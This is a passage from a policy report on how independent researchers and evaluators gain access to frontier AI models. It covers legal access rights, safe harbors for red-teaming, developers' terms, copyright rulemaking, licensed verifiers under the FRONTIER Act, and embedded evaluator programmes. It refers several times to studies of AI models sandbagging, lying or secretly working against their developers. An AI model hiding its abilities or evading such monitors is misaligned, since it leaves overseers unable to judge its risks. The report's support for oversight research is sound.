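| How deep is the access? | Black-box for all; deeper for vetted researchers, but generally not white-box | Mediated access that fits the audit's scope | Up to fine-tuning, versions without safeguards and model internals | Public and non-public data |
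| Who pays? | Companies or the state, with public control over who receives funding | Preferably a central fund | Developers | Calls for dedicated support, which does not yet exist |
| Who may block publication? | No one by default, with exceptions for trade secrets and sensitive information | Not the company; a registry would hold summaries | Developers should give up some control and not impose unreasonable secrecy agreements | The DSA requires researchers to publish results free of charge |

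### Choices a statute would have to make

The proposals leave much for a legislature to decide, including whether researchers apply for tailored access or use a standard package. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has compared similar options for online services in a report. A standard package gives researchers no say over which data they get, when, or in what form. An independent intermediary could vet researchers, provide secure access and help settle disputes. For AI models, a standard research interface would be quicker to use, but the sandbagging team would benefit only if it included fine-tuning or another form of deeper access.

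A legislature must also decide how deep the access should go. Goyal and colleagues have tested how far more data and computing power can make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They repeated this for three tasks:

- **Measuring fairness.** The auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. Extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model.
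- **Detecting manipulation.** The auditor had to work out whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different input. Here access to the model's internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. The first layer of internal access was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

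The first two tasks used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. But the results suggest that a statute should match access to the research question instead of setting one level for everybody. A team studying discrimination might prefer thousands of free queries to access to the model's activations. Sandbagging involves a misleading answer, so it probably has more in common with the other two tasks, and a team studying it would have a stronger claim to deeper access.

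The law would also need a procedure for handling developers' objections. If a developer could veto a project by citing security or trade secrets, access would again depend on its goodwill. If it had no chance to object, the public body might approve a project without knowing about a serious risk. The developer could instead give evidence to the public body, which would make the decision, subject to appeal in court. The Commission already handles objections to its appointed experts in a similar way. The public body would need enough technical staff to judge the evidence itself.

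### Would vetting favour well-known institutions?

A legal access right would probably favour established, well-funded researchers, at least at first. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle under the EU's Digital Services Act, in which researchers often need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for the time and legal help required to apply for data. Early-career researchers and small organisations suffer most. A right of access to AI models could put them at a greater disadvantage, because applicants might also have to show that they can protect dangerous information.

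Tougher credentials would not necessarily produce better research, either. Raji and colleagues cite several studies that found changes in licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on the quality of US accountants, and another that found stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. Training has a better record. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

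These professions are quite different from AI research, but the findings support vetting a team's project and security arrangements instead of its reputation. The DSA already approves researchers for a particular project, although it requires them to belong to a research organisation. A public body could also offer security training, standard contracts and shared facilities, so that small groups would not have to create their own. Under Hartmann's lower tier, a team with no track record could use black-box results to show that its question deserved deeper access. A university with a legal department would still have an advantage, but a famous name helps at least as much under the alternative of private agreements.

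### Who counts as civil society?

EU law defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research or education that involves it. The body must also be non-profit or have a recognised public-interest mission. Harrington and Vermeulen note that this definition can exclude groups that also do advocacy, and that these groups are more likely to study AI's effects on society.

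Hartmann's solution is to define vetted researchers broadly enough to cover NGOs and journalists. One reason to include them is that investigative journalists exposed the fraud at the German payments company Wirecard after several audits had failed to. Journalists investigating Rotterdam's welfare fraud system also handled access deep enough to examine how the city had trained its algorithm. But a broad definition could admit a think tank funded by a rival developer, or a law firm suing the company whose model it wants to inspect.

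A statute could set the same conditions for every applicant instead of defining civil society. It could require them to disclose their funding, show that they have no commercial interest in the result, explain their method, meet security rules and commit to publishing. An advocacy group could meet these conditions, while a competitor's front organisation should fail if it discloses its funding honestly. Groups that have already campaigned against a developer would be harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such groups would not want to damage their reputation with a false accusation. This gives limited reassurance, because developers also have reputations to protect, and Hartmann and colleagues do not trust them to audit themselves. It would be safer to require the group to register its method before it gets access and to let another team repeat the tests than to rely on either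 side's reputation.

### Would researchers still depend on developers?

A legal right to study a model is of little use to a team that cannot afford to run the tests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes computing power as essential for many kinds of auditing and research. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to pay, for example by offering free credits to use the model. But they warn that a developer that controls outsiders' pay can put pressure on them.

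Research on other kinds of audit suggests that auditors' work can suffer when they depend financially on the company they audit. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors produced more accurate reports when they were paid from a central pool rather than by the company they were auditing. They also cite research finding that financial auditors did lower-quality work when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Academics who hope for a grant or a job from a developer may face a similar temptation, although the studies did not test this.

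Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy into a public fund that supported vetted projects. The industry would bear the cost, but no company could reward a friendly team or withhold money from a critical one. Computing power is harder to separate from the developer, because researchers usually have to fine-tune a closed model on servers the developer controls. The statute could give each approved project a fixed computing allowance that the developer could not reduce, and have the fund reimburse the cost. The statute would also need to limit how much of the team's work the developer could see. The Commission can already require developers to switch off logging during its own evaluations, and a team testing for sandbagging would need similar privacy.

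## The case for protecting researchers from bans and lawsuits

A legal right of access would need a new law, a body to vet applicants and probably a fund to pay for the tests. Some researchers who already study models through ordinary accounts are asking only for a safe harbor, which is an assurance that developers will not ban or sue them for this work. It could come from a developer's own policy or from a law.

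The main argument for a safe harbor is that developers' rules deter safety researchers more than criminals. Both may ask a model for something dangerous, but researchers have more to lose from a ban or a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors published in March 2024, warns that the rules can discourage honest people from investigating weaknesses that malicious users already exploit.

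### What developers' terms forbid

Anyone who opens an account accepts a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the model, and terms of service, which let the company close accounts or go to court over violations. Usage policies tend to ban the outputs that safety researchers look for. For example, a team cannot measure how readily a model produces hate speech without trying to make it produce some.

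Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024. They recorded whether each company offered researchers legal protection and how it treated users who appeared to break the rules.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a prompt | Lets users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
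| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

Even the partial safe harbors were weak. Anthropic's and Meta's mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and each company alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its model if they reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

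More recent terms are still restrictive. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. It listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the longest, and checked the other companies' terms against that list. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting past a model's safeguards. The study concludes that the terms would rule out independent research on how easily safeguards fail, even when the purpose is red teaming.

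The terms also affect research that has little to do with safety testing. OpenAI required its own review and approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting approval. Anthropic restricted systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. This restriction could be a problem for social scientists who study sentiment. Rules against deception could apply to psychology experiments that mislead participants about whether they are talking to a person.

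The study proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, as long as the project had appropriate ethical oversight. The addendum could follow the pattern of the academic licences that universities already sign for commercial software and datasets. It would be cheaper for universities than monitoring five sets of terms that can change at any time.

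The study compared wording and did not interview researchers. It therefore shows what developers could punish, but not how often they do so or how many projects researchers have dropped.

### How often researchers lose access

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how serious the cases were or whether the companies had good reasons. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

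The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, an artist who worked with the scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned Southen twice after the first results appeared. It also changed its terms to threaten users who tried to violate intellectual property rights with legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too without refunding the subscriptions. Longpre, Southen and their co-authors put the cost of such suspensions at hundreds of dollars.

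In another case, a ban limited what researchers could study. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a team that tested the safeguards of several chatbots. Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts on its chatbot, Ernie, so the team could run only a small experiment on it. The team left Ernie out of the main study partly for this reason and partly because the chatbot focuses on Chinese. The team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble, and the Office cites several other studies of commercial models that went ahead without apparent difficulty.

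Suspensions may also deter researchers from starting some projects. Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions with peers, that many researchers wait for someone else to test a model first and then copy that person's methods. Some study milder problems than they otherwise would, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers who depend on an account for other work have particular reason to be careful.

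The paper acknowledges that its discussions involved people who had chosen to do safety research and left out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. This could make the fear look less damaging than it is. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a safe harbor and gave no figures. The documented cases show that bans can disrupt good research, but nobody has yet measured how much research the fear of bans prevents. A survey that included people who had abandoned projects would be a good start.

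### Why researchers want two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Both would cover research into any output the usage policy prohibits, as well as traditional security flaws.

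Researchers need protection from both bans and lawsuits because a company can end a project by banning the researcher, without going to court. A technical safe harbor, which protects against bans, would still leave them exposed to lawsuits. US developers might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, or section 1201 of copyright law, which restricts bypassing digital locks.

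The legal promise would cover any researcher who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, such as protecting users' privacy and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing. It would not protect someone who used a model to commit fraud and called it research. Nor could it shield researchers from criminal law, and in some places merely generating certain images is a crime.

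Protecting accounts is harder, because a developer has to decide quickly whether suspicious prompts come from a researcher. One option is to let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse linked to those keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggest a trial through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers.

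The paper also sketches a system based on registration and appeals:

1. Before starting, researchers register their names, institution, account key, timeline and the prohibited topics they plan to test.
2. If the developer's systems flag an account, the developer looks for a matching registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the developer checks that the institution is recognised, that the prompts fit the plan and that the researchers have followed the disclosure rules.
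4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account, but it must explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor.
5. The researchers can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

This would suit the university team, which could register its plan to test for sandbagging before it asked any dangerous questions. But the system might not have helped Southen, who was not working for a recognised research institution. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers could choose only a few partners or exclude their critics. People could also pose as researchers, and they call for more evidence on whether their proposals would increase misuse.

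### What developers have done since

The campaign had an early success in January 2024, when OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, although the authors found the scope somewhat unclear. An open letter followed in March, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, according to Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

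The letter does not seem to have persuaded the industry as a whole. Almost a year later, a Stanford HAI brief found that company policies still did not let researchers bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. The people who wrote the brief had also helped write the letter, so they were not neutral, but the terms that Davidson and colleagues collected in November 2025 support their finding.

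In March 2025 Longpre and another group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a broader system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use standard report forms and follow shared rules of engagement, and developers would run disclosure programmes that covered more than security bugs and included a safe harbor. They also proposed a way to pass reports to every company a flaw might affect, which would help because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on another.

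In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws to its clients, announced a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor". Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

HackerOne's safe harbor improves on the older company policies in two ways. *Safe Harbor* explains that a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and that it cannot withdraw the protection retroactively. A client that wants to switch the safe harbor off also has to ask HackerOne to do it.

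But adoption is optional. HackerOne turns on its safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programmes, while clients have to select the AI version themselves. Adopting it does not change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge and still leave out its newest model. Because the promise is about legal action, a company could probably still suspend a researcher's account.

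CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. A sandbagging study would not easily fit this definition, because it needs many repeated tests and might find nothing to report. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice have promised not to retaliate, though this too is voluntary.

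### The attempt to change US copyright law

Supporters have also sought protection from the US government. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a purpose that copyright law otherwise allows. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office.

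Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI and for sharing the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers asked for a broader exemption that covered good-faith research into trustworthiness in general. Klyman and Longpre, two of the open letter's organisers, represented the academics.

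The Register recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, mainly because section 1201 probably did not apply to the research in the first place. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three kinds of barrier that researchers face:

- **Accounts.** Most district courts have held that logging in with valid details is not circumvention, even if the user has no permission. Opening a new account after a ban may break the terms of service, but it does not break a digital lock.
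- **Limits on the number of queries.** These limits restrict how quickly people use a service and do not control access to a copyrighted work. Researchers who slow down their queries are closer to obeying the limits than to circumventing them.
- **Safeguards.** Countless ordinary prompts pass through a model's filters, so the filters do not lock anyone out of a work. A prompt written to get a forbidden answer goes through the same process as any other prompt.

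The Register also found that an exemption would not solve the researchers' main problem, because companies control their own services and could still close accounts. The recommendation cites a passage from Longpre and colleagues' own paper, which says that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. This is a fair criticism of the petition, but it strengthens the argument for a technical safe harbor.

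The evidence was also weak. Supporters said section 1201 had a chilling effect but could not name a study it had stopped, and the Register saw no sign that AI companies had used it to deter this kind of research. The Register thought an exemption could even do harm by implying that similar research not covered by it was illegal.

NTIA (2024), the federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the Register and supported an exemption for AI research. It agreed with the Register about accounts and query limits, but thought getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions could count as circumvention. It also accepted researchers' general statements about the chilling effect as evidence. The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

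Some supporters still saw good news in the decision, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher sued by a developer under section 1201 could now cite the government's view that the law probably does not apply. The Register also considered this kind of research valuable and likely to be fair use. However, a court could side with NTIA on hidden instructions. The decision's reasoning also covers only the methods the petitioners described, so it would not help someone who broke into a developer's login system.

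The next round of exemptions has begun. Petitions were due in August 2026, and supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, a request for AI research would need examples of projects that section 1201 itself had prevented.

### Computer-crime law and proposals to Congress

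Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people with computer crimes for good-faith security research. AI researchers can rely on this policy less than people who test ordinary software can, because it covers finding and fixing security flaws, and it is unclear whether a biased answer or a hidden ability counts as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance and, without any, created its own framework.

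A policy on prosecutions also doesn't stop a developer from filing a civil lawsuit, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. Longpre and colleagues therefore think protection from criminal charges may need to be written into law before researchers can rely on it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress add a safe harbor for research on generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the bill that would give vetted researchers access to social media companies' data. It also proposed that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offer rewards for finding safety flaws in AI systems. A safe harbor has a practical advantage over a new access right, because Congress could restrict lawsuits and bans without setting up a body to examine every application for access.

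Congress has not passed that bill, and the three main federal bills on frontier models in 2026 rely instead on licensed auditors or government evaluators. The Register suggested in 2024 that Congress and other agencies might be better placed than the Copyright Office to deal with AI research, but no one has yet taken up the problem.

### What a safe harbor cannot open

Even a generous safe harbor would protect only tests that researchers can already run. The university team would still need the developer's agreement to fine-tune a model or read its activations, and it could not study an unreleased model because it would have no account that gave it access.

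Longpre and colleagues describe a technical safe harbor as a precondition for broader research, not a substitute for deeper access. For now, many researchers use models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, which they can test on their own computers without fear of a ban. But findings about Llama may not apply to a closed model that many more people use.

A safe harbor and an access right would therefore work well together. Researchers with a legal right to use a model could still be sued over their results, so they would also need a safe harbor. But a safe harbor alone might not let them see the evidence that mattered. One advantage of starting with the safe harbor is that developers could adopt it immediately. It would also help people who would struggle to pass formal vetting.

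### Who decides what counts as good faith

Every version of the proposal needs someone to distinguish research from misuse. If the developer decides, as Anthropic and Meta did under their 2024 policies, it can withdraw protection from the researchers who embarrass it most. A court would be more independent, but too slow for a team that has lost its account halfway through a project. Under the "Research Use" addendum, the decision might fall to university ethics committees, which are used to protecting human participants, but many would have little experience judging whether a test could help someone build a weapon.

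An independent reviewer with technical expertise and a short deadline, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, looks like the best option for reviewing account suspensions. Courts could remain the last resort for lawsuits. The reviewer would need to see the prompts that caused the suspension and the team's registered plan, and the developer would have to accept the decision. None of the voluntary schemes described here guarantees all of this.

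The reviewer would also need a standard to apply. When a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice in security research. Security researchers have spent decades working out how long to wait before publishing a flaw and how much detail to include, but AI researchers have fewer settled practices. Longpre et al. found that their colleagues disagreed about which kinds of red teaming were acceptable, whether to warn a company before publication, and whether to release the prompts that had worked. Until researchers and developers settle more of these questions, two people acting in good faith could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment.

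## The case for licensed auditors and negotiated access

A developer and a researcher are less likely to argue about good faith if they agree beforehand who may test a model and on what terms. One approach would therefore leave most external scrutiny to a few professional evaluators, working under a government licence or a contract with the developer. Academics could work for these evaluators or use developers' research programmes, but they could not demand access themselves.

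The main attraction of this approach is the depth of access it allows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models try to undermine human control, adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally before release, and that others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. It concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. A developer could give that access to half a dozen people, but could hardly give it to every qualified university team.

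This argument is weaker for questions like the university team's, because fine-tuning a model does not require interviewing anyone or reading internal messages.

Professional evaluators can also develop skills and security habits that a visiting academic may lack. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers seem to trust such arrangements. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

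Finally, supporters want clear responsibility. If an auditor misses a serious danger, the government knows who signed the report and can revoke the auditor's licence. If 30 independent teams had each studied a different part of the model, it would be much harder to hold anyone responsible.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a licensing scheme for IVOs in detail. It would work as follows:

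1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules within 180 days of the law's enactment. Applicants submit a plan that covers their tests, staff, subcontractors and how they will keep their methods up to date. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each "very large" developer hires a licensed IVO. This means a company that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.
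3. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. It can impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.
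5. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model.
6. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry.

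An IVO would have to judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, as well as check whether the company follows its own policy. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A sandbagging study could therefore be within scope if the model was hiding an ability that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not if it was hiding its skill at legal reasoning.

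If the university team worked as a subcontractor, it would take on the IVO's obligations on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, while the IVO would remain responsible for the final report.

The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer failed to act. But victims of a disaster could rarely sue the IVO, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. A careless IVO would therefore risk little more than its licence and reputation.

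According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party auditing, and was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say the revised version would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement. The revised bill still relies on IVOs, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

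### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Without a licensing law, developers decide who gets access to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

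*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

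### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each has an agreed subject to study. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two, with METR and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

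| Assessor | Subject | Access | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning traces | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
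| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training by analysing model internals | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

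The agreements give assessors some protections. Apollo says OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

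However, OpenAI still controls the access. It approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise.

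### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's code of practice makes access less dependent on private bargaining. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks.

Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test a new model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. Once the model is on the market, they also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators.

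The code also contains something close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. A developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

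Under these terms, the university team could test a version with fewer safeguards but would have no right to fine-tune. The developer still chooses among the applicants, and the code does not define an "adequate" number of evaluators. If the developer rejected a team unfairly, the team could complain to the AI Office, but the code would not entitle it to access.

### Programmes for ordinary academics

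Most academics will never join an embedded team. They are more likely to apply to a programme that offers free accounts or credits for queries. This support can make a large study affordable, but it does not by itself give researchers access to a model's internals.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined such programmes' statements about the period after a researcher wins access. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, started with 15 programmes and kept the ten that were open to applications and met the study's other criteria on 19 September 2026. AI developers ran six of them, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. A public agency, two universities and an academic consortium ran the others.

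Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements for the researcher's institution, but there were only three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who could apply. They were much less clear about what came next:

- Six did not say how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of whether researchers used the access or what they achieved with it.
- Between five and seven did not say who was liable for how it was used.
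- Eight or nine did not clearly establish that a researcher could begin the intended work without further action by their institution.

The figures are given as ranges because two AI-assisted readings of the documents often differed in interpretation. The last figure includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, so it does not mean that most researchers get stuck.

Lavinda still faced a delay after winning a workspace for 25 people. The university's policy covered even free AI tools, so Lavinda had to ask its IT department whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information. After 18 days, Lavinda had received an automated ticket but no substantive reply. This is a single case over a short period, described by the person who made the request, so it is weak evidence of how common such delays are.

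It does show that a developer's consent may not be enough. A statutory access right would not have helped Lavinda either, because the developer had already agreed. Professional evaluators have an advantage because they can set their own rules for using models and do not need a university's permission.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company it studies?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the developer pays the evaluator, selects it or can end the work. The blogger Gyges (2026) makes this case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal authority to stay if Anthropic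 wants it to leave.

Money is the easiest part of the objection to answer, at least for non-profits. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and tokens (the units in which they sell use of their models). Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Gyges argues that free tokens are worth a great deal of money, but an evaluator that uses them only for testing does not profit from them as an auditor profits from a fee. The evaluator still needs the tokens to do its work, so the remaining problem is that it depends on developers for access.

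Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone gave RAND the money intending it to reach METR. Public declarations of funding would help readers judge such links.

Licensing could strengthen the financial ties, because a developer would probably pay its IVO directly. The July bill's safeguard against this covers a different auditor, the separate firm that developers must hire each year to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill bars that firm and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payments that depend on the audit's results. It has no equivalent bans for IVOs and leaves the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Lawmakers could extend the bans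 to IVOs. They could also pay IVOs from a central fund, which made environmental auditors more accurate in the trial that Raji and colleagues describe.

The problem of developers choosing their own IVO is harder to fix. A licence would stop a developer from hiring an obviously unqualified friend, but the developer could still look for the most lenient IVO on the list. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The text does not limit this to the IVO that the developer chose. If the government used this power often, lenient IVOs would risk exposure. The GAO's annual report would help Congress spot a wider problem, but the GAO could only recommend changes.

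The choice of evaluator matters even more under private agreements. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of a check on the company.

A licensing law also makes it harder for a developer to escape scrutiny by ending a contract. Under the July bill, a very large developer could presumably replace its IVO but could not go without one, and violations would cost up to $1 million a day. Dismissing an IVO would not suppress a critical report, because the Under Secretary would receive it at the same time as the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, face mainly bad publicity if they end their agreements early. That could be a serious deterrent now, while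 many people are watching them closely, but it would be unwise to rely on it permanently.

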